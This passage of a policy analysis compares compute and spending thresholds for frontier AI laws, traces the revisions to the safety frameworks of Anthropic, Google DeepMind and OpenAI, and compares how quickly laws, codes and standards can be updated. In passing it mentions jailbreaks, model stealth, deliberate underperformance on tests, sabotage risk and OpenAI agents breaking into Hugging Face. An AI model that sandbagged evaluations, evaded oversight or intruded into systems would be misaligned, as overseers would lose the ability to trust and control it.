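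Inference is harder to deal with, since the same model can run for a second or an hour on a problem while the amount of computing used to train it stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in S.B. 1047. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computing to train.

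Even the total computing used to train a model is becoming difficult to define. Developers use existing models to generate data for new ones, and a regulator has to decide whether to count the computing that went into that data. The regulator also has to decide whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved point. If models one day learn continuously while people use them, training may have no clear end. Two states could therefore write the same computing threshold into law and still disagree about which models it covers.

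The shift may not be permanent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) presents the end of pretraining's dominance as likely but disputed, and grants that a breakthrough in scaling would restore much of the trigger's value. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025 anyway. On their account, the trigger would then mostly err by catching too many models rather than too few, as computing gets cheaper.

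### The alternatives

A law could define its scope by dangerous abilities directly, as one of the EU's routes does. But someone would then have to test a model to know whether the law applies, which gives a developer that wants to stay outside the law a reason not to test thoroughly. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this objection themselves, and they concede that nobody has found a model property that is a better proxy than compute.

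Another known option was to base the threshold on spending. A late amendment to S.B. 1047 in 2024 added a requirement that the computing used to train a model cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan go further and base the trigger on the developer's spending instead of on any model. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the technology and is easier for legislators to follow. Financial regulators have long set requirements by the size of the institution.

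A spending trigger would miss a company that builds a dangerous model for less than $1 billion a year, and lawyers could argue over which research counts as "advanced". But it would cover a well-funded company that has little revenue because it has no product yet. S.B. 53's framework duty doesn't apply to such a company. The trigger would also cover a large developer's small reasoning models without anyone having to count operations.

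### Compute as a cheap first filter

The best defence of the trigger is that it only has to identify which developers to examine. A developer can estimate its training compute before the model exists, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. Large training runs need scarce hardware and a lot of energy, so regulators have some chance of noticing them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* credits compute with keeping regulation narrow, since it focuses attention on a few rich companies rather than on the people who use their models.

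Some mistakes are tolerable in a first filter. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous one is worse, so the defence is more convincing where regulators can also bring in models below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup>. Even there, the threshold may have more influence over which models are scrutinised than the Act's drafters intended, because an office with limited staff needs a place to start looking and a definite cutoff provides one. California has no comparable power, so an accurate threshold is more important there.

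### What switching would cost

For now, changing which companies the law covers would cost fairly little. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and those companies already record what they spend. Most of their compliance work, such as writing a framework and testing for dangerous abilities, would stay the same under a different trigger, and the largest companies would be covered either way.

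Coordination would be a bigger problem, because a state that switched alone would cover a different list of developers from its neighbours. When Britain changed to metric units, the difficulty was similarly in getting everyone to switch together. The Commission can revise the EU's threshold itself, while California's legislature would have to pass a new act.

Nobody owns the spending trigger or stands to profit from its adoption, so Pierson's point about missing entrepreneurs holds. His worry about learning holds only in part, because critics found the trigger's weakness quickly without any price signal. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* described it five months after o1 appeared, and Ball and Ramakrishnan had drafted a replacement by July 2025. Getting what they learned into the law is slower, as Pierson would predict.

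### The EU's choice and California's

The EU's original choice looks like second-degree path dependence, a reasonable decision that later evidence made look worse. In December 2023, o1's release was nine months away and most progress still came from pretraining. The negotiators knew that any number would become outdated, so they included the other routes and a duty to update. This classification deserves moderate confidence. It would change if evidence showed that the negotiators ignored both a clear warning about inference and a workable alternative.

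It also covers only the original decision. The EU has known about the weakness since 2025, so keeping the threshold is now an informed choice. If a better trigger would bring a net gain and the Commission still didn't adopt it, the case would become third-degree, an avoidable error. That is harder to establish because the Commission can designate models individually, which lets it repair particular omissions without replacing the rule.

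California's law comes closer to an error that was avoidable when it was made. Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53 at the end of September 2025, a year after o1's release and less than three months after Ball and Ramakrishnan published their sample text. The drafters were still making substantial changes that July. The weakness and an alternative were already known, and a law that already used company revenue could presumably have used company spending.

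The third-degree label is plausible for California but deserves low confidence, because the evidence doesn't yet show that a spending trigger would have brought a net gain. S.B. 53 had already removed some of the trigger's faults by counting post-training and adding the revenue test, and a large developer with one model above the threshold has to write a framework even if its smaller models fall below it. To support the label, someone would have to identify developers or models that a spending trigger would have caught and S.B. 53 missed, subtract those that only S.B. 53 would have caught, and show that the difference in risk was large enough to justify the change.

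## How often have the voluntary frameworks changed, and how deeply?

Voluntary frameworks are easier to change than statutes, and the sceptics' most visible evidence is how often companies have revised them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published fifteen versions between them in less than three years.

| Developer | First version | Later versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Eight, up to 8 July 2026 | 128 days |
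| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025, 17 April 2026 | 233 days |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 15 April 2025 | 484 days |

The dates come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's are from the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's are from a list on Google DeepMind's safety page, and OpenAI's are printed on its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

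Anthropic's average gap between versions is misleading because the gaps vary so much. The company waited 392 days before its first revision and 286 days before its rewrite of February 2026, then published four more versions in under five months. Half of its eight gaps were shorter than 44 days. Google DeepMind has updated its framework more steadily, with gaps that shrank from 263 days to 207.

These three companies were also among the first to write frameworks, so their pace may not be typical. The nine other developers in METR's comparison, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, have promised to update their frameworks, but that doesn't mean they have done so. If the template is becoming fixed anywhere, it is more likely to be in a framework that its developer has never revised than in Anthropic's.

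### From a footnote to a rewrite

A version count gives a changed footnote the same weight as a new policy. Anthropic's eight revisions include both.

| Version | Days since the previous one | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger; lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six |
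| 2.1, March 2025 | 167 | Split the AI research threshold in two; added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 44 | Excluded more insiders from its security standard |
| 3.0, February 2026 | 286 | Rewrote the whole policy |
| 3.1, April 2026 | 37 | Reworded the AI research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | 27 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
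| 3.3, May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | 43 | Revised the AI research threshold again; reduced the number of employees who must receive complete risk reports |

In version 2.2, for example, Anthropic changed the wording of a footnote on its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, a set of safeguards that included protection against model theft. The footnote excluded from this protection attackers whom Anthropic did not claim it could stop. Until May 2025, these were only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic (2026) calls this change minor in its revision log.

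Anthropic reasoned that a weapons disaster would probably involve many people using an unguarded model. They would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard the same month it first put ASL-3 into use, and a reader who only counted versions would not know that the promise had shrunk.

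Thresholds have changed in both directions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, added "Tracked Capability Levels" below its existing critical levels. They are meant to catch significant risks earlier, and Google applies proportionate safeguards to them. One covers a model's stealth and awareness of its own situation. A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, while a model at a tracked level needs only an assessment of that risk. On its face, this tightens the framework, because Google now has a procedure for models that are worrying but not yet critical.

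Anthropic's treatment of autonomous replication is better evidence for the sceptics. In 2023 the company made a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help a trigger for stronger safeguards, called ASL-3. A year later it explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that replication at that level did not justify ASL-3, so it turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts more testing.

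Anthropic removed this placeholder after thirteen months, whereas the 10<sup>26</sup> compute threshold, also a stopgap, is now in California law. This is what one would expect if laws are harder to revise than company policies, though two cases can't establish a rule.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made its deepest change in version 3.0. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), begins with a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would have to pause if the safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next threshold.

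The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, and issue a Risk Report every three to six months. The more demanding safeguards, such as security that could stop most state-backed thieves, are now recommendations to everyone. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if the company is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched.

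One of the three main reasons Anthropic (2026) gives in the post announcing the rewrite is that the thresholds turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out how high the risk was, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

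Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

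A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but it changed the policy because it thinks the situation is likely.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, give the most careful outside assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative. They worried that without the pause commitment Anthropic would be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would treat the change as permission to weaken their own frameworks. A pause would also have been a credible signal to outsiders, and a report admitting high risk will not have the same effect if the company releases the model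 anyway.

They became more positive on closer reading, noting that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place and that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also thought that a commitment the company would not keep was worse than an honest statement of its limits. The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. As for lock-in, they don't expect today's frameworks to remain adequate, and they are glad that Anthropic is still willing to challenge the usual approach.

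Their main remaining complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. The Roadmap has had some visible effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that does at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for discovering weaknesses. Anthropic, which both wrote the goal and judged whether it had been met, declared it met on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

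Other critics have been harsher. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who says the rewrite abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. This fairly describes how most people had understood the old policy, but it overstates how firm the policy was, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct the impression that its promise was binding.

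### OpenAI's second version and its promised third

OpenAI has revised its framework less often, but its one known revision was substantial. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It no longer tracks persuasion, as it did in 2023. The Decoder reports that OpenAI put less understood dangers, such as autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance on tests, on a separate list for research.

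OpenAI also gave itself room to change its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

A company can improve its framework's design and still commit to less. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, and for its proper attention to misaligned models that a company uses internally. But the post also points out that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how certain it must be that a safeguard works, and concludes from this that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

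A further rewrite began in 2026. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was reworking the framework after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face a month earlier. On 1 September, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the threshold. It was still applying the 2025 revision then, since its *Path to Astra* links to that version.

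It is unclear whether the new version has appeared. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases, a safety review before a model can move to the next stage, and training without live access to the internet. OpenAI could have made these changes of practice with or without a new framework. If version 2 was still current on 18 November, it had lasted 582 days, about three months longer than the version it replaced.

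In those months OpenAI paused internal training, held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and restructured the systems in which it trains and tests its models. Counting versions can therefore miss large changes as well as exaggerate small ones. Anthropic has also changed its practice outside the policy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes voluntary steps that the company, which he runs, hopes to "formalize over time". It has already begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's.

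### Which way the revisions went

Frequent revision shows that the companies can easily change the text of their frameworks, so the text is not locked in as economists use the term. It is harder to tell whether the companies changed it because they had learned something or because a promise had become inconvenient.

Anthropic has widened the exceptions that let it loosen its own restrictions in response to competitors. In 2023 it allowed this only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund record that the second version extended the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Strong safeguards were still the default, and Anthropic could lower them if others fell short. Since February 2026 the default has been weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise to the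 higher standard only if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Google makes a similar allowance. When it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing one more adds little risk. Google lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies among the documents that informed its own, so the companies may have copied one another, or they may have responded separately to the same competition. Either way, the allowance has spread as companies revised their frameworks, and it is hard for any one company to give up because doing so alone would put it at a disadvantage.

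Other revisions made Anthropic's policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the trust a say over outside reviews, and version 3.4 requires the company to disclose every time it removes something from a public Risk Report. But version 3.4 also reduced the number of employees who must see the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive for a growing company to share that widely. Overall, Anthropic has added reporting and oversight while loosening its promises to hold a model back.

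The AI research threshold is useful for checking whether Anthropic changed its framework when it was convenient, because five of the framework's eight revisions added or changed this threshold as the company's models approached it. Until February 2026, a model crossed the lower of two such thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company then had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework removed both the threshold and the requirement for a written explanation.

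This probably looks worse than it was. A complete rewrite takes more than two weeks to prepare, so that announcement is unlikely to have caused the rewrite. Anthropic had also begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models without waiting for one to cross the threshold. Still, the company removed a threshold because it was hard to apply, when it could have treated doubtful cases as crossings.

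The remaining threshold was higher. Under the current version, a model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automated research. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which makes a ninefold improvement. A year at double speed would therefore bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

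Version 3.4 specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research a great deal but progress from other sources slows by as much, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because the threshold is supposed to mark the start of a self-reinforcing process. The decision is defensible, but it made the threshold harder to reach while the company's tools were improving quickly.

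Anthropic nevertheless declared, in a filing with the US securities regulator, that it had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed with the company's August report that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based its declaration on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not crossed the threshold.

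This episode is consistent with both views of the rewrite. Williams and Freund would expect a company to admit more readily that it has reached a threshold when the admission no longer risks forcing a pause. A critic would reply that the admission was easy because it had so few consequences. The episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have stopped under the old policy, and Williams and Freund already thought that unlikely before Anthropic dropped the pledge.

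### What every revision kept

Across twelve revisions, none of the three companies gave up capability thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for helping amateurs make weapons no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the company dropped in the rewrite, but it still uses an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background. Anthropic has also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, since the first version. All three companies still say they expect their frameworks to change.

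The forum post *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* objected to the thresholds in 2023 and favoured limits on the probability of an accident. The companies have since moved some way towards that. Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Google now assesses a model's risk before and after applying safeguards, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, which is close to how other industries manage risk.

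But the thresholds still determine which models get this attention. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels counts as acceptably safe for further development and release. If the list omits a danger, the later steps can't catch it, which was another of the forum post's objections. Google says it continues to look for new kinds of risk, so the list can grow.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the thresholds in its policy as far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and blamed the immature science of testing. It kept the thresholds but changed what happens when a model crosses one. The new policy calls for a strong argument that the model is safe, in place of the old policy's list of controls. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

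The evidence does not show that thresholds are locked in, even though they have survived twelve revisions and Anthropic, one of their main users, openly criticises them. Anthropic has not named a better instrument that it would adopt if switching were easier. A case for lock-in would have to show that developers can already estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to do without thresholds, and Anthropic's biological trial is a reason to doubt that they can.

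## How quickly can codified AI rules be updated?

Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy within weeks if it found a better instrument than capability thresholds. Under a law, the developer still writes its own framework, but a legislature or an agency sets the requirements it must meet. A law can let developers revise their frameworks whenever they like while its own requirements hardly change, as is roughly the case in California.

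### What a developer may change under S.B. 53

S.B. 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer will revisit and update it, including any criteria that trigger an update. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing satisfies the law.

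After a "material modification", the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that S.B. 53 doesn't define the term. In 2025, Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard and called the change minor. A developer that took the same view of a change under S.B. 53 might not think it had to publish a justification.

No official has to approve a revision, and developers may weaken their frameworks. On a literal reading of the 30-day rule, a developer could lower a safeguard first and explain the change a month later. Other duties make this harder to do quietly. A large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework by the time it releases a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But a developer that openly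 drops a commitment and gives its reasons complies with these rules.

OpenAI keeps its voluntary policy separate from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is a compliance framework, meaning a document that a developer writes to meet its legal duties. It serves as OpenAI's framework under S.B. 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI promises to assess it at least every 12 months and to publish the reasons for any material update within 30 days. These commitments closely follow the legal minimum. The company's lawyers oversee the updates, and material ones go before a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and the board of OpenAI Ireland.

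OpenAI continues to develop its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it says may go beyond current legal requirements. This lets the company try out new ideas without revising its separate legal document, but California may not be able to enforce commitments that appear only in the voluntary framework. Parts of the legal document are also unsettled. OpenAI calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory and says its approach to harmful manipulation may change substantially.

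### What only California's legislature may change

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions in S.B. 53. "Frontier model" contains the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, "frontier developer" depends on that threshold, and "large frontier developer" contains the $500 million revenue test. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, along with the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies. It should also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company tell before training a model whether the law will apply.

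These criteria don't clearly favour either the compute threshold or the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. A company can plan both its computing and its research budget in advance, but outsiders would struggle to check either.

The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, but they have no effect unless legislators pass a bill. S.B. 53 took 265 days from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature, and it came into force at the start of 2026. If a bill based on the first recommendations moved at the same pace, the governor could sign it in the autumn of 2027 and it would probably take effect in January 2028, more than three years after OpenAI's o1 exposed the weakness in the threshold.

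The recommendations also deal only with who is subject to the law. S.B. 53 schedules no review of the ten matters that a framework must describe, or of the definition of catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident). The ten matters include capability thresholds, so nobody in California has a duty to re-examine the requirement that critics of thresholds most dispute.

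The drafters did delegate one decision. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting rules, which developers can then follow instead. It must withdraw the designation if those rules no longer qualify. The legislature chose to ask for advice on the compute threshold rather than give an agency similar power over it.

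### Delegated acts and scheduled evaluations in the EU

The EU made the opposite choice about its threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* directs the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law under a power granted by the EU's legislators.

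Article 97 of the AI Act sets the procedure for delegated acts, and its current wording is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Once the Commission notifies them of a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this by another three months. The act enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they won't object. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this, and either can revoke it at any time.

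The period for objecting to a European Commission act lasts three to six months, about as long as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken to revise their own policies. But the Commission also needs time to prepare the act, and no deadline requires it to decide whether a change has become necessary.

The Act schedules other reviews. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to check two lists every year: the high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, and the practices that the Act prohibits. Neither list contains the compute threshold or the duties that apply to the most capable models. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must assess whether the AI Office, its department for supervising those models, has enough powers and resources. The Commission's first report on the whole Act is due by 2 August 2029, five years after the Act entered into force, with further reports every four years.

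After a critical report, the Commission would still have to propose an amendment to change the Act, and the Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it. Changing Article 55, which contains the main duties for models with systemic risk, requires the same process because it isn't among the articles open to delegated acts. The Commission can propose amendments without waiting for a scheduled report, as it did with the 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules, which it proposed well before the first report was due.

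### The Code of Practice

The duties in Article 55 are broad, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. According to the law firm Kennedys, a signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been or will be materially undermined. The Code is stricter here than S.B. 53, which lets developers choose the triggers for an update. METR (2025) has drafted a model framework for signatories, with a section on updates that covers the triggers for an assessment, its contents and a changelog.

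The Code itself has a slower cycle. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Code was published on 10 July 2025, so the first review should come by July 2027. Publication was ten weeks after the 2 May deadline set by *Article 56* of the AI Act. The drafting had nearly 1,000 participants, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). A ten-week delay is small for a project of that size, but repeating the whole exercise every two years would be a lot of work. The AI Office has said that it may propose a streamlined process.

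Developers also have to accept the changes. The AI Office will invite signatories to sign each updated version of the Code, and signatories can withdraw at any time. A company that withdraws must still obey the AI Act, but it would have to show its compliance in some other way. A revision can therefore make the Code stricter only for companies that agree to it, which gives the AI Office a reason to be cautious.

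The Commission used to be able to get around this problem by approving a code through a formal act, which gave the code general validity throughout the EU. The Parliament and the Council removed this power in the Omnibus in July 2026, on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect and that formal approval was not strictly necessary. Future revisions will therefore need less procedure, but the Commission can no longer give them general validity.

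Outside organisations had asked for regular revision from the start. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argued for it because research on evaluations, metrics and benchmarks was still under way. interface, a European think tank, thought the Code's success would depend partly on whether the AI Office created mechanisms for updating it. The promise to review the Code every two years partly meets these requests, but it sets no deadline for a new version.

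### Technical standards

Technical standards take the longest to update, and they influence frontier frameworks indirectly. S.B. 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. OpenAI says its compliance framework draws on ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, and on the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

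At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), committees of experts nominated by national standards bodies draft each standard. The national bodies comment and vote on the draft, and ISO publishes it if enough of them approve, often about three years after the work began. At least every five years, ISO holds a systematic review in which the national bodies vote to keep, revise or withdraw the standard. ISO 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. A vote to revise it would start another round of drafting, and the new edition might not appear until after 2030.

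NIST can move faster because it doesn't need the votes of other countries' standards bodies. It published its framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023. It planned to hold a formal review no later than 2028, with comments from people who work on AI, and may revise the text before then.

The first harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act are late. The Commission requests these technical standards from European standards bodies, and a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the law. The Commission originally asked for them by April 2025. In July 2026, the Parliament and the Council still cited their "delayed preparation" as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and they postponed the high-risk rules partly for this reason.

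These standards apply to high-risk uses of AI, not to frontier frameworks, so they are only indirect evidence about how fast a standard for frameworks would change. Their lateness is, if anything, the opposite of lock-in, because a standard can't lock anyone in before it exists.

The Omnibus could plausibly lead to lock-in later. The legislators want the Commission to request further standards that build on the AI Act's harmonised standards, for products covered by both the AI Act and other EU safety laws. Once the new standards exist, a committee that changes the underlying AI standard may need several other committees to change theirs too. People could agree that a clause is out of date but still put off revising it because so many other documents refer to it.

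### How the intervals compare

| Text | Who can change it | Interval | Date of the next or first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind | The company | Four to eight months on average so far | None fixed |
| Developer's framework under S.B. 53 | The developer | Review at least yearly; 30 days to publish a material change | First yearly review in 2026 |
| Developer's framework under the EU Code | The developer | Assessment at least every 12 months, or sooner if its adequacy is in doubt | Depends on when the model reaches the market |
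| Definitions in S.B. 53 | The legislature | Yearly recommendations, with no duty to act on them | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | When necessary; three to six months for objections | None fixed |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, for companies that sign the new version | Review at least every two years | About July 2027 |
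| AI Act as a whole | The Parliament and Council | Report every four years | First report due by 2 August 2029 |
| NIST's framework | NIST | Formal review within about five years of publication | No later than 2028 |
| ISO 42001 | National standards bodies, voting through ISO | Review at least every five years | By December 2028 |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | European standards bodies | First editions not yet complete in July 2026 | Originally due in April 2025 |

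At their average pace, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would revise their policies three to six times between reviews of the Code, and seven to fifteen times over a five-year ISO cycle.

This comparison probably makes the law look faster than it is. The company figure is the time between actual revisions, whereas most of the legal figures are the longest time allowed between reviews, and a review may change nothing. On the other hand, officials may begin a review early, and the two companies are unusually active. OpenAI took 16 months to revise its framework for the first time, so a yearly review may lead slower companies to revise sooner, provided they treat it as more than a formality.

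The laws do not seem to have slowed developers' voluntary work so far. Anthropic published five versions of its policy in just over six months after S.B. 53 took effect. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can keep a separate document to comply with the law and revise that document much less often.

### Is some slowness useful?

A binding rule is supposed to stay in force even when a company wants to be rid of it. In the findings of S.B. 53, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but they wanted a law because not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. A law that companies could change as easily as their own policies would add little to what they were already doing.

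This is a good defence of the duty to publish a framework and comply with it, but a much weaker defence of S.B. 53 as a guarantee of what the framework contains. S.B. 53 lets a developer remove a commitment like the pause commitment Anthropic replaced in February 2026 from its legal framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Having to publish the change may embarrass the company, but the law doesn't prevent it from making the change.

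An outdated legal minimum also does limited damage as long as companies can exceed it, as OpenAI says its voluntary policy may. It still wastes effort and may give false reassurance, because a company can meet every requirement even when the requirements don't cover an important danger. It does more damage if staff who could be developing better tests spend their time documenting the old ones.

The case for making rules slow to change is weakest for technical numbers. Keeping the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations doesn't hold a company to any promise if that number no longer identifies the right developers. The EU's arrangement seems better, since changing the main duties requires new legislation but changing the threshold doesn't. But the Commission could also raise the threshold under pressure from industry, and opponents of the change would have only a few months to persuade the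 Parliament or the Council to object.

California guards against that risk by requiring the legislature to approve every change to the threshold. As a result, the number most likely to become outdated is also among the hardest parts of the law to correct. The state department's yearly written recommendations help a little, since they make a bad threshold harder for legislators to overlook, but S.B. 53 does not require legislators to vote on them.

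## Have legislatures really corrected AI laws quickly?

California's legislators can ignore the department's advice on S.B. 53, but sceptics can point out that lawmakers elsewhere have changed AI laws without waiting for a scheduled review. Colorado, New York and the European Union each amended a major AI law within about two years of passing it. California enacted a narrower law exactly one year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill.

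| Law | Enacted | Changed | Days between | Days left before the duties began | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 28 August 2025 | 468 | 157 | Delay |
| Colorado AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 14 May 2026 | 727 | 47 | Redesign, mostly narrower |
| EU AI Act | 13 June 2024 | 27 July 2026 | 774 | 6 | Delay, with a new prohibition |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 98 | 280 | Narrowing, with some additions |
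| California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | S.B. 53 signed 29 September 2025 | 365 from the veto | Does not apply | Narrowing |

The American dates are when the governor signed or vetoed each bill. The EU dates are the date of the Act and the day its amendment entered into force.

### Colorado's delay and its new law

The Colorado AI Act, S.B. 24-205, dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophe, so it is only indirect evidence about frontier safety frameworks. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers and the companies using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Those companies also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year. LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records final votes of 41 to 22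 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate.

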